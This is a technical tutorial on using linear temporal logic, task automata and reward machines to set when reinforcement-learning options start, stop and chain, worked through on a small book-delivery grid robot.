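# Linear temporal logic for starting, stopping and constraining options in reinforcement learning

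## Options, temporal logic and the automaton that connects them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to act from numerical rewards. An option is a skill that lasts several time steps. It has a rule for where it may start, a policy for choosing actions while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "fetch the book, then go to the desk, and never enter the water". Software can translate an LTL formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite set of states. Its current state records how much of the task the agent has completed. Researchers use these automata to set when options start and stop and to rule out unsafe behaviour.

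Options originated in reinforcement learning in the late 1990s, while LTL comes from the study of program correctness. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) traces LTL to a 1977 paper by Pnueli and surveys its recent uses in robot learning, where neural-network policies have made behaviour harder to analyse by older methods.

### Markov decision processes and options

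The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition distribution p(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a reward for each transition and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, whatever came before. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

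r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where rₖ is the reward after the k-th action. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after the ninth action adds 0.9⁸, about 0.43, to the return. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards.

Each action in an ordinary MDP lasts one time step. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) looked for the smallest extension of this framework that would allow longer courses of action, and proposed the option, a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The policy π chooses actions while the option runs. The termination condition β gives, for each state, the probability that the running option stops there.

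An agent can start an option only in a state in I. It draws an action from π, and the environment moves to a new state s′. With probability β(s′) the option stops there and the agent selects another one; otherwise the agent draws its next action from π, and the same test applies in the next state. Sutton and colleagues give the example of a hand-built policy for docking a mobile robot with its battery charger. The initiation set could be the states in which the charger is in sight, and β could equal 1 when the robot has docked or the charger is out of sight. The policy then needs to be defined only on I. A single primitive action can also be treated as an option with β = 1 everywhere.

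In a Markov option, both the action and the decision to stop depend only on the current state. A timeout breaks this condition, because the state alone does not show how long the option has been running. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow semi-Markov options, in which both choices may depend on everything since the option began, but on nothing earlier. Running option a and then option b forms a longer option that is in general semi-Markov, even if a and b are both Markov, because the action in a given state can depend on whether a has finished.

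A meta-policy μ(o | s) chooses the next option o when the previous one stops. Because each choice takes a variable amount of time, the resulting decision process is a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) rather than an MDP over single steps. An SMDP specifies, for each state and choice, an expected reward and a joint distribution over the next state and the time taken to reach it. Sutton and colleagues prove that for any MDP and any fixed set of options on it, the process that selects only among those options and runs each to its end is an SMDP. This holds because the MDP, π and β together determine an option's reward, final state and duration. All three depend only on the option and the state where it began, since the option may look back no further than its own start.

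The theorem lets an agent plan with an option as though it were one large action. If the option runs for k steps, its reward model and transition model are

R(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ]

P(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γᵏ · Pr(o stops in s′ after k steps).

The discount sits inside P, so a late arrival counts for less than an early one. The best achievable value then satisfies

V(s) = maxₒ [ R(s, o) + Σ P(s′ | s, o) V(s′) ],

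with the maximum over the options available in s and the sum over all s′. When the agent has no model it can learn option values from experience instead. After an option that started in s, lasted k steps, collected discounted reward r and stopped in s′, the update is

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ maxₒ′ Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ],

where α is the step size.

Sutton and colleagues showed how options speed up planning on a grid of four rooms, where a move went astray one time in three. They gave the agent eight options, two per room, each leading to one of the room's two hallways. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with primitive actions spread correct values outwards from it by one cell per iteration, while planning with the hallway options gave every cell an accurate value after two iterations. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could no longer solve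 the task, and the planner needed the primitive actions as well. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) keep the same triple in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning. They warn that a fixed set of options can exclude the best behaviour and that a badly matched set can slow learning down. They also point out that the theorem's SMDP view assumes that the agent runs each option to its end, so it fails if the agent may interrupt options or blend several of them.

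The triple does not record what the agent did before the current option began. A task whose steps must happen in a certain order needs such a record, and the task's formula determines what the record must contain.

### From grid cells to formulas

For example, a robot starts in cell A3 of a ten-cell grid. It can move left, right, up or down, and for simplicity we assume every move succeeds.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
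|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | | start | | |
| **B** | book | | water | | desk |

The three atomic propositions are book, desk and water. The labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions true there, so L(B1) = {book}, L(B5) = {desk}, L(B3) = {water}, and the other seven cells have the empty label ∅. Entering B1 counts as picking up the book, and entering B5 with the book counts as delivering it. As the robot moves, it produces a sequence of labels σ₀, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, called a trace. LTL formulas are true or false of traces, so two routes with the same trace satisfy the same formulas.

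The grammar of LTL is small. A formula is a proposition p, or a combination of formulas through "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "next" (X) and "until" (U). Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, give the meaning by induction, one clause for each way of building a formula. At position i of a trace:

- p holds if p belongs to σᵢ;
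- ¬φ holds if φ does not, and φ ∧ ψ holds if both do;
- X φ holds if φ holds at position i + 1;
- φ U ψ holds if ψ holds at some position k ≥ i, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including k.

F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. "Eventually" includes the present, so F desk holds when the agent is in the desk cell. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. Much of the literature writes ○, ◇ and □ for X, F and G.

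The task of the example is

F(book ∧ F desk) ∧ G ¬water.

The nesting in the first conjunct requires a visit to the desk after a visit to the book, because the inner F desk has to hold at a position where book holds. Without the nesting, F book ∧ F desk would accept the two visits in either order. The order also depends on the labels being exclusive, since entering a cell that contained both the book and the desk would satisfy F(book ∧ F desk) at once. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) uses the same nested pattern for a standard test problem in which a taxi picks up a passenger and then delivers them. It uses ¬q U p for reaching a goal p while avoiding a bad state q on the way.

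### Finite traces and decisive prefixes

The clauses above assume an infinite trace because LTL was developed for programs meant to run indefinitely, but a robot's episode ends. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), De Giacomo and Vardi studied LTLf, which keeps LTL's syntax but evaluates formulas over finite traces. They found it less expressive than it might appear and proposed LDLf, a more expressive logic that requires almost no extra computation.

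Some formulas change meaning on finite traces. G ¬water requires dry cells only through the last position, and F desk requires a visit to the desk by then. Any formula that begins with X, even X true, fails at the last position because there is no next position.

A finite prefix of an infinite trace can settle whether the trace satisfies a formula. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define a bad prefix as a finite trace that no infinite continuation can turn into a satisfying one. A good prefix is a finite trace that satisfies the formula under every infinite continuation. A formula is a safety formula if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, and co-safe if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. A formula is co-safe exactly when its negation is a safety formula.

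G ¬water is a safety formula whose bad prefixes are the finite traces that contain water. F(book ∧ F desk) is co-safe, and its good prefixes are the finite traces in which book appears and desk appears later. Their conjunction is neither safe nor co-safe over infinite traces. The robot might still walk into the water after delivering the book, so the conjunction has no good prefix. A robot that wanders forever on dry cells without touching the book violates the task, but it could still fetch and deliver the book at any moment, so this violation has no bad prefix.

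Ending the episode at delivery removes the difficulty, since nothing can follow that would undo the success. For such episodes the task is equivalent to

¬water U (book ∧ (¬water U desk)),

which is co-safe. Read over an infinite trace, this second formula would allow the robot into the water after the delivery, and the original would not. Whoever writes the specification has to decide which of the two they mean.

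Deciding whether an LTL formula is a safety formula is PSPACE-complete in general, but the formula's syntax often gives the answer. Kupferman and Vardi cite the result that a formula is a safety formula if it is in positive normal form, where negation appears only directly in front of propositions, and its only temporal operators are X and G. A similar test for co-safety, also in positive normal form, allows X, U and F but not G. *The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) relies on the co-safety test for the part of a specification that describes what the agent must achieve, and puts prohibitions such as G ¬water in a separate safety part.

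The reason a prefix is bad can also be hard to see. In Kupferman and Vardi's example, G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)), a single position without p violates the formula whatever follows, because the alternative requires q to be both true and false at the next position. The trace doesn't show that contradiction. They call a bad prefix informative if it shows the whole violation, and they expect formulas with uninformative bad prefixes to be rare in practice because such formulas contain some redundancy.

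Some tasks have no decisive prefix. Manganaris and colleagues describe an agent in an office building that must visit two offices infinitely often, G F O₁ ∧ G F O₂, which no finite trace can confirm or refute. Such tasks need an automaton on infinite words, commonly a Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace if its run passes through an accepting state infinitely often. An ordinary finite automaton is enough for a delivery that ends the episode.

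### The task automaton

A task automaton has a finite set of states, a start state, one or more accepting states, and a transition function δ(q, σ) that gives the next automaton state for the current state q and the label σ. Each edge has a guard, a Boolean formula that is true of exactly the labels for which the automaton takes that edge. Guards save listing every label separately, which would be tedious because even three propositions allow eight labels. A self-loop guard holds when the automaton stays in its current state, and an exit guard holds when it moves to another state.

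The automaton for F(book ∧ F desk) ∧ G ¬water, over episodes that end at delivery, has four states:

| Automaton state | Self-loop guard | Exit guard for progress | Exit guard to "failed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing fetched (start) | ¬book ∧ ¬water | book ∧ ¬water, to "book fetched" | water |
| book fetched | ¬desk ∧ ¬water | desk ∧ ¬water, to "delivered" | water |
| delivered (accepting) | none, the episode has ended | none | none |
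| failed | true | none | none |

In each of the first two rows, every label satisfies exactly one guard, so the automaton always has exactly one next state. Because no cell carries two propositions, "book ∧ ¬water" could be shortened to "book" and "desk ∧ ¬water" to "desk". If a cell could hold both the book and the desk, the first row would need another edge directly to "delivered", with the guard book ∧ desk ∧ ¬water. The automaton enters "failed" exactly when the trace so far has become a bad prefix, and the guard "true" on the last row keeps it there.

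The next table shows two routes. The robot collects the book on both, then returns along row A on the first and heads straight for the desk along row B on the second.

| Step | Successful route | Automaton state | Failing route | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A3, ∅ | nothing fetched | A3, ∅ | nothing fetched |
| 1 | A2, ∅ | nothing fetched | A2, ∅ | nothing fetched |
| 2 | A1, ∅ | nothing fetched | B2, ∅ | nothing fetched |
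| 3 | B1, {book} | book fetched | B1, {book} | book fetched |
| 4 | A1, ∅ | book fetched | B2, ∅ | book fetched |
| 5 | A2, ∅ | book fetched | B3, {water} | failed |
| 6 | A3, ∅ | book fetched | B4, ∅ | failed |
| 7 | A4, ∅ | book fetched | B5, {desk} | failed |
| 8 | A5, ∅ | book fetched | | |
| 9 | B5, {desk} | delivered | | |

On the failing route, the label at step 5 satisfies the guard "water", and visiting the desk two steps later changes nothing. Going to the desk first would only lose the robot time. The label {desk} satisfies the self-loop guard ¬book ∧ ¬water, so the automaton stays in "nothing fetched" and the robot can still go back for the book. If the episode ends while the automaton is in "nothing fetched" or "book fetched", the finite trace does not satisfy the formula, even though the robot has done nothing forbidden.

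For larger formulas, people construct the automaton with software such as SPOT, which Araki and colleagues mention. Kupferman and Vardi show that an automaton that recognises every bad prefix of a safety formula can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. They also show that, for most formulas that people write, a slight change to the standard automaton for violations lets it recognise at least one bad prefix of every violating trace, instead of every one, with no growth in size. This is enough to detect every violation.

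### Why the cell is not enough

The book lies to the left of cell A3 and the desk to the right, and the only dry connection between the two sides runs through A3. The robot should go left from A3 when it has fetched nothing and right once it has the book. A deterministic policy that depends only on the cell always picks the same action in A3, so it cannot complete the task. A policy that chose randomly between left and right in A3, and did likewise in the other cells where the two legs of the journey require different actions, would eventually deliver the book after a lot of wandering.

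For example, suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 on delivery and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9, and acts optimally after its first move.

| First move from A3 | Return with nothing fetched | Return with book fetched |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 |
| right | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 | 0.9² = 0.81 |

The better action in the same cell changes with the automaton state, so the robot needs a little memory. Wen and colleagues distinguish a memoryless strategy, which maps each state to an action, from a finite-memory strategy, which also has a memory value and a rule for updating it. The state of the task automaton can serve as the memory value and δ as the update rule.

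The product process puts this memory into the state. Its states are pairs ⟨s, q⟩ of an environment state and an automaton state, and its actions are those of the environment. When action a takes the robot from s to s′, the label of s′ fixes the next automaton state, δ(q, L(s′)). The product process therefore reaches the pair of s′ and that automaton state with the environment's own probability, p(s′ | s, a). A pair of s′ with any other automaton state has probability 0.

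In each step, as Araki and colleagues specify, the environment moves first, then the labelling function evaluates the new state, and then the automaton moves according to that label. Since the next pair depends only on the current pair and the action, the product process is an MDP, and an ordinary policy on pairs can act differently in ⟨A3, nothing fetched⟩ and ⟨A3, book fetched⟩. The product has a larger state space. Ten cells and four automaton states make 40 pairs, although only 27 of them can occur here, even if the robot keeps moving after a failure. For example, ⟨B1, nothing fetched⟩ cannot occur, because the automaton leaves the "nothing fetched" state when the robot enters B1.

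Conventions differ on when the automaton receives its first label. In the trace tables, its first input is the label of the starting cell. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines the labelling function on transitions, L(s, a, s′), so the automaton receives its first label after the first action. Under the tables' convention, a robot that started on top of the book would have the book at once. If the labels on transitions describe the cell the robot enters, the robot would first have to leave the cell and come back, or make a move that kept it there. The two conventions agree in the example because the starting cell has an empty label.

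Because the product process is an MDP, the theorem of Sutton and colleagues applies to it, and a set of options on the product gives an SMDP. The delivery needs only two options. One goes to the book and terminates in B1 (β = 1 there), and the other goes to the desk and terminates in B5. Both avoid B3. The meta-policy runs the book option in "nothing fetched" and the desk option in "book fetched", so it makes two choices of option instead of nine choices of action. Combined into a single option on the original MDP, the two are semi-Markov, since the combined option goes left in A3 before the book is fetched and right afterwards. The same behaviour is Markov on the product process, because the product state includes whether the book has been fetched.

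### Reward machines

A reward machine adds rewards to a task automaton, which by itself only classifies traces. Toro Icarte and colleagues define it as having a finite set of states with an initial state, a set of terminal states, a transition function that takes the current machine state and label, and a reward part. In the general form, the reward part assigns each machine state a reward function over environment transitions. In the simple form, it returns one number for each machine state and label, so every edge of the diagram carries a guard and a number.

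Their own example has nearly the same structure as the book-and-desk task. A robot in an office building has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decoration. The machine stays in its first state until the robot reaches the coffee, then in its second until the robot reaches the office. The edge from the second state to the terminal state gives a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward. The book-and-desk automaton becomes a simple reward machine if the edge from "book fetched" to "delivered" gives a reward of 1 and every other edge gives 0.

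The reward from such a machine depends on history when only the environment state is considered, so entering B5 gives a reward of 1 on some occasions and 0 on others. On the pairs ⟨s, q⟩, the reward depends only on the current transition. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy on the pairs has the same expected discounted return whether one treats the environment and the machine as two components or as one product MDP. Standard learning methods therefore apply without change.

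A problem from Littman and colleagues shows that rewards without memory can fail even on a very small task. An agent should reach a goal without ever touching a bad state, and it has two actions. Action a₁ passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. Action a₂ reaches the goal without touching a bad state with probability 1 − p, but with probability p it gets stuck in a bad state forever. For any p below 1, the agent should take a₂, since a₁ always touches a bad state. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 and each step in a bad state gives a penalty r, with γ = 0.8. Action a₁ then has value 0.8 − r. The total discounted penalty for being stuck forever is r/(1 − 0.8) = 5r, so a₂ has value 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr. With p = 0.1, the agent prefers a₂ once r exceeds 0.16. With p = 0.3, no positive penalty makes the agent prefer a₂. Raising r only widens a₁'s advantage, because the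 expected penalty for being stuck, 1.5r, is larger than the penalty r for one bad step.

The return adds up visits to bad states, but for the task it matters only whether there were any. One bit of memory, recording whether a bad state has occurred yet, fixes this. Littman and colleagues get that bit by combining the environment with a small process built from the formula. A reward machine for ¬bad U goal records the same bit by moving to a failed state at the first bad step, and it gives a reward of 1 only for a goal reached before then. Action a₁ then earns 0 and a₂ earns 0.8(1 − p), which ranks the actions correctly for every p below 1.

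According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, a reward machine can express any reward that depends on history only through finitely many regular expressions, the patterns that finite automata can recognise. Because it has finitely many states, it cannot count without bound. A reward for the third delivery of the day needs a few more states, but a reward that rose with every delivery, however many there had been, would need infinitely many.

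## When an option stops

In the delivery example, the book option stops in B1 and the desk option stops in B5. Those stopping points are enough while the robot keeps to the dry route. But the robot may step into the water, find the way to the desk closed, or receive a message that cancels the delivery. The stopping rule determines whether the meta-policy regains control when one of these events happens.

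### Four stopping rules

Three stopping rules follow naturally from the formula and its automaton, and a fourth uses a step counter. In the table, s is the state the robot has just entered and q is the automaton state in which the option started.

| Rule | The option stops when | Termination condition |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal rule | a chosen proposition p becomes true | β(s) = 1 exactly when p ∈ L(s) |
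| Guard rule | the self-loop guard e becomes false | β(s) = 1 exactly when L(s) does not satisfy e |
| Automaton rule | the task automaton changes state | β(⟨s, q′⟩) = 1 exactly when q′ ≠ q |
| Time limit | the option has run for τ steps | β = 1 exactly at step τ |

Araki and colleagues use the subgoal rule in their Logical Options Framework. *LTL-Transfer* (2022) uses the guard rule for skills it transfers to new formulas. *Scalable Signal Temporal Logic Guided Reinforcement Learning via Value Function Space Optimization* (He, Liu and Ji, 2024) gives every option the same preset time limit.

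The automaton rule also works without an explicit automaton. *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) tracks a task by progression, which rewrites the formula after every label so that only the unfinished part remains. For example, F(wood ∧ F diamond) becomes F diamond once the agent collects wood. The remaining formula can replace q, and an option can stop when that formula changes. The program has to simplify formulas before comparing them, or the same requirement written in two ways would look like a change.

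To compare the rules, suppose the robot has just picked up the book in B1 and starts a badly trained desk option that heads straight along row B. The subgoal is desk, the guard is ¬desk ∧ ¬water, and the time limit is three steps.

| Step | Cell and label | Automaton state | Subgoal rule | Guard rule | Automaton rule | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B1, {book} | book fetched | start | start | start | start |
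| 4 | B2, ∅ | book fetched | continue | continue | continue | continue |
| 5 | B3, {water} | failed | continue | **stop** | **stop** | continue |
| 6 | B4, ∅ | failed | continue | | | **stop** |
| 7 | B5, {desk} | failed | **stop** | | | |

Only the guard rule and the automaton rule stop the option because of the water. Under the subgoal rule, the robot goes through the water and stops at the desk, as it would after a good delivery. The time limit runs out in B4; with τ = 2 it would have run out in the water, but only by coincidence. The automaton keeps reading labels under all four rules, so a meta-policy that checks the automaton state after the stop will find "failed" in every case. If it checks only the cell, it will miss the failure under the subgoal rule and the time limit. None of the rules prevents the robot from entering the water, because the option tests β only after the robot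 has entered the new cell.

The guard rule and the automaton rule agree here because the automaton stays in "book fetched" exactly as long as ¬desk ∧ ¬water is true. They can disagree when an agent runs an option in an automaton state that has a different guard. Suppose the robot already has the book but runs the book option, whose guard is ¬book ∧ ¬water. If it passes through the desk cell, the automaton moves to "delivered" and the automaton rule stops the option. Under the guard rule, the option continues because the label {desk} still satisfies its guard. The guard rule needs only the current label, so a skill can keep its rule when the task changes, whereas the automaton rule needs the current task's automaton.

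### Cases that separate the rules

Suppose a closed door blocks A4, so the robot can reach the desk only through the water. If its policy avoids the water, the subgoal is out of reach. No label ever contains desk or water, so the option runs forever under every rule except the time limit. Klissarov and colleagues give the similar example of a ready-made door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door because the door needs an unusual push and jiggle.

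An endless option also stalls learning, because the SMDP method updates Q(s, o) only when the option stops. Sutton and colleagues describe intra-option methods that avoid the wait by learning about a Markov option from fragments of its execution. The simplest remedy is to stop the option when the guard fails or after τ steps, whichever comes first. The time limit makes the option semi-Markov unless the state includes a step counter. Another remedy keeps the option Markov by giving it a small chance of stopping in every state. If β is always at least 0.05, the option lasts at most 20 steps on average and has less than a 1% chance of running beyond 100.

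Suppose someone spills water around the book, so that B1 has the label {book, water}. The subgoal rule stops the book option there, and the stop looks like a success. The guard rule also stops it, but would set β = 1 for either proposition. The automaton moves to "failed" because its exit guard for progress is book ∧ ¬water.

If the book and the desk share a cell instead, a single label takes the automaton straight to "delivered". A meta-policy that always runs the desk option after the book option would then start the desk option in the desk cell. Since an option acts before it tests β, the robot might leave that cell even though the delivery is already complete.

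Suppose a cancellation arrives while the robot is carrying the book along row A, and the robot should then return the book to B1. It will instead continue to the desk under both the subgoal rule and the guard rule. The guard rule doesn't stop it because a label containing only "cancelled" satisfies ¬desk ∧ ¬water. The original automaton also has no edge for the event. For the robot to respond to the cancellation, whoever writes the task has to add "cancelled" to the formula and make sure that the labelling function can output it.

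When the message arrives, the new automaton leaves the state "book fetched", and the automaton rule stops the option at once, even if the option's policy is older than the new formula. The guard rule stops the option at once only if someone has also updated its guard. If the message arrives when the robot is in A2, an immediate stop leaves it two moves from B1. Without that stop, the robot makes four more moves to the desk and then six back to B1. With a time limit, the delay before the option stops depends on how many steps remain.

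Suppose an option should stop at the desk, in cell B5, if the robot has the book and continue if it doesn't. The robot is in B5 either way, so no single value of β(B5) is right for both cases. A semi-Markov option would help only if the robot picked up the book during that same option. On the product process, the rule is β = 1 at ⟨B5, delivered⟩ and β = 0 at ⟨B5, nothing fetched⟩. A rule such as "stop on the third crossing of A3" would require more automaton states or a separate counter, because the delivery formula does not count crossings.

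### Interrupting an option

An agent can also take control back before the option's own rule would stop it. Sutton and colleagues let the agent compare two values at each step. Q(s, o) is the expected return if the current option o continues to its end and the meta-policy μ takes over afterwards. The value of choosing a new option immediately is

V(s) = Σₒ′ μ(o′ | s) Q(s, o′).

The agent may interrupt option o in state s whenever Q(s, o) < V(s). Sutton and colleagues prove that this never lowers the value of any state, and that it raises the value of every state from which the agent has a positive probability of interrupting an option. The proof first considers a policy that allows interruptions only in the first option and then follows μ. This policy is at least as good as μ, because each interruption replaces a lower expected return with a higher one. Applying the same argument to every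 later option gives the theorem. The theorem assumes exact values, so an agent with poor estimates may switch to an option that only appears better.

In one example, an agent crosses a plane using seven controllers, each of which leads to a landmark and stops there. The best route from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps. If the agent can interrupt a controller before it reaches its landmark, it cuts the corners and needs 474 steps. The best policy over primitive actions needs 425. In another example, a mass must move from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One controller brings it to rest at 1 and another brings it to rest at 2. Since the first controller stops only when the speed is almost zero, the mass has to brake halfway, and the trip takes over 200 steps. Switching controllers early reduces this to 121.

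Interruption can keep the delivery robot out of the water, which none of the stopping rules could do. Suppose the desk option normally follows row A, but a slip puts the robot in B2, where the option's policy moves right, into the water. With a reward of 1 for delivery and 0 otherwise, continuing is worth 0 because delivery is impossible after that move. If the meta-policy would choose another option that leads back to row A, the agent switches before the label changes. Once the robot is in the water, every option is worth 0, so comparing their values gives no reason to switch.

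*On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) works out what an agent loses by committing to each option until it ends. It separates two functions that the option triple combines in β. The termination function determines the problem the option learns to solve, including where its reward stops accumulating. The interruption function determines when control returns to a higher level. The two functions are equal when the agent commits to each option, but under reselection control returns at every step while the option's learning problem stays the same.

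They hold the options fixed and compare the best meta-policy for each of the two ways of running them. Running each meta-policy both ways gives four expected returns. The numbers below come from their grid example, where each step gives a reward of −1.

| Meta-policy | Return with commitment | Return with reselection |
|---|---|---|
| Best for commitment | J_C = −12 | J_B = −11 |
| Best for reselection | J_D = −14 | J_A = −8 |

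For a hierarchy with two levels, a meta-policy over options, they prove that J_A ≥ J_B ≥ J_C ≥ J_D. The inequalities J_A ≥ J_B and J_C ≥ J_D hold because each meta-policy is the best one for its own way of running. The inequality J_B ≥ J_C holds because an optimal meta-policy, asked again at any step, picks an option at least as valuable as the one already running. The total loss from commitment is therefore

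J_A − J_C = (J_A − J_B) + (J_B − J_C).

The part J_B − J_C comes from running options to their end after training, and the part J_A − J_B comes from having trained the meta-policy for commitment.

The grid has two corridors to the goal, and each option leads to a cell five steps away. In the left corridor, the robot has a 50% chance of being thrown two cells ahead, past its current subgoal. A committed robot turns back to reach the subgoal, so it needs 12 steps whether or not it is thrown. A robot that reselects keeps going, so it needs 10 steps if it is thrown and 11 on average. In the right corridor, one cell throws the robot to the far end half the time. A robot that reselects can step off this cell and back on until it is thrown, and it reaches the goal in 8 steps on average. A committed robot would have to walk back from the far end to its unfinished subgoal, so it needs 14. A planner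 that assumes commitment therefore favours the left corridor, where reselecting afterwards only lowers the average from 12 steps to 11, still three more than reselecting in the right corridor.

The general proofs assume bounded rewards and a minimum probability of termination at every step. With more than two levels, J_B ≥ J_C also requires that every choice available to a lower task be available to the higher one. Liu and Jing give a counterexample where this condition fails and reselection makes the higher task worse. The environment must also be Markov, so a meta-policy for a temporal formula would have to reselect on the product process.

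The experiments support both parts of the loss, but more strongly in some tasks than in others. In a four-room grid with random slips and eight learned options, the average route took 28.9 steps with commitment and 23.4 with reselection using the same policies. Learning values for reselection reduced the average to 16.8. In a simulated task where a four-legged robot had to reach a target under random disturbances, reselection raised the success rate from 49% to 72% without retraining. On three other robot tasks, the gain was only two or three percentage points. For a simulated running robot, the average return rose by 0.5% with two options and 7% with eight, but both increases were small compared with the variation between runs.

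Liu and Jing nevertheless advise against reselection while options are still learning, because it cuts an option off before that option reaches its reward and lets another option choose the actions that follow. In the four-room grid, agents that reselected from the start of training did worse. Liu and Jing's methods therefore mostly commit to each option while collecting experience and reselect after training. The same separation would help with a cancelled delivery. A desk skill could learn under the subgoal rule and run with the automaton rule as its interruption function. The new formula would then change when the skill returns control, but not what it has learned.

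### Stopping and succeeding

Under the guard rule, an option can stop because it succeeded or because it failed. Under a time limit, it can also stop before either happens. The robot therefore needs a separate test for success. The desk option succeeds if the final label satisfies the exit guard desk ∧ ¬water while the automaton is in "book fetched".

The probability of success is the total probability of all the stops that pass the test. The transition model P(s′ | s, o) does not give this probability directly, because it discounts each arrival by the number of steps taken. With γ = 0.9, a guaranteed arrival after six steps has weight 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, about the same as a 59% chance of arrival after one step.

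He et al. remove the discount by setting γ = 1. They show that if an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, the optimal value of a state equals the probability that the optimal policy reaches the goal from there. They use the learned values of four navigation skills, each for a zone of a different colour, to plan which skill to run next. The theorem applies to exact optimal values, which learned values only approximate. It also gives the probability of ever reaching the goal, with no time limit, while each of their options stops after τ steps. A state far from the zone can therefore have a high value even if the robot will still be on its way when the option ends.

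An option may also end with the correct label without achieving the intended effect. In the grid, entering B1 counts as picking up the book, but a real robot can reach the table and close its gripper without grasping the book. An option with the subgoal "at the table" would stop there, and the automaton would record the book as fetched. A better subgoal is "holding the book", if the robot's sensors can detect the grasp.

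*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) gives three conditions for relying on a robot: it understood the request, its internal picture of the world is still accurate, and its actions had their intended effects. Quartey's PACTS method trains skills that generate movements together with predictions of their symbolic effects, such as whether the robot is holding an object. A planner can use these predictions to combine skills, monitor progress and replan after a failure. The predictions can be wrong, so they help most when the robot can compare them with what it observes.

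### Chaining one option to the next

When an option stops, the next one must be able to start. Sutton and colleagues define the composition of options a and b so that the agent skips b if a ends outside b's initiation set. Li and Belta (2016), in *A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Method for Persistent Time-Sensitive Tasks*, rule out such endings with the condition

{s : β₁(s) > 0} ⊆ I₂.

For option 2 to follow option 1, it must be able to start in every state where option 1 might stop. The two then work as a single option with option 1's initiation set and option 2's termination condition.

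Li and Belta specify tasks in signal temporal logic, which uses numerical conditions such as x > 3 and puts time windows on "eventually" and "always". The logic also gives each trajectory a robustness, a number that is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when the trajectory violates it. The robustness of a condition such as x > 3 is the margin x − 3, and the robustness of several conditions joined by "and" is their smallest margin.

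Their options stop where robustness is highest. In one region of their test, x and y are both strictly between 1 and 5. The subgoal rule would stop the robot on entry, for example at (2, 3), where the robustness is 1. Under their rule, the robot continues to the centre (3, 3), where the robustness is 2. The extra step gives some margin against a later slip but takes time, which matters when the formula has a deadline.

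The test used a 15 × 15 grid where a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.7. The robot had to visit regions A, B and C in every 40-step window, indefinitely. Li and Belta gave the meta-policy three single options and four chains (AB, AC, BC and ABC), and rewarded each choice with the robustness of the resulting trajectory. If an option ended before the window did, they shortened the window to match, so that the reward would not depend on earlier options. The meta-policy's state contained only the robot's position, not the regions it had already visited. Chains partly made up for this, since BC went to C only after B.

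After 1,200 training episodes, the agent moved through the regions as intended in two sample runs, although the policies had not yet converged. Adding the other orderings, for a total of 15 options, raised the average reward by 34.8% and lengthened training from 36 to 44 minutes. Li and Belta note that their algorithm finds a satisfying policy only if the supplied options can produce a satisfying trajectory.

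Their chaining condition was trivially true in this test, because every option could start anywhere. In the delivery example, what the condition requires depends on the stopping rule. Under the subgoal rule, the book option can stop only in B1, so the desk option needs only B1 in its initiation set. Under the guard rule, the book option can also stop in the water, so the desk option must be able to start there too, although the task has already failed. Under a time limit, the book option can stop wherever the robot might be after τ steps. He and colleagues also let every option start anywhere, which satisfies the condition for any stopping rule, but a desk option that may start in B2 can still take the robot straight into the water from there.

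## When an option may start

If the desk option's initiation set I left out B2, the robot could not start the option there and walk into the water. But the definition of an option lists the states in I without giving reasons. A state might be left out for any of three reasons. The policy may be unable to reach its goal from there. The skill's symbolic precondition, a Boolean formula such as "holding the book" that describes what the skill needs before it starts, may be false. Or the current task may forbid what the policy would do next.

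### Success, precondition and permission

Suppose a delivery option has the agent walk to the desk and put the book down. Its policy goes straight along whichever row the agent starts in, A or B.

| Where the option would start | Policy reaches the desk | "Holding the book" | Task permits the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2, with the book | yes | true | yes |
| A2, with the book, door closed at A4 | no | true | yes |
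| A2, without the book | yes | false | yes |
| B2, with the book | yes | true | no, the next cell is water |

The robot should start the option only in the first case. With the door closed, it would wait at A3 without breaking any rule. Without the book, it would reach the desk with nothing to put down, though the formula allows this. From B2, it would bring the book to the desk after violating the task.

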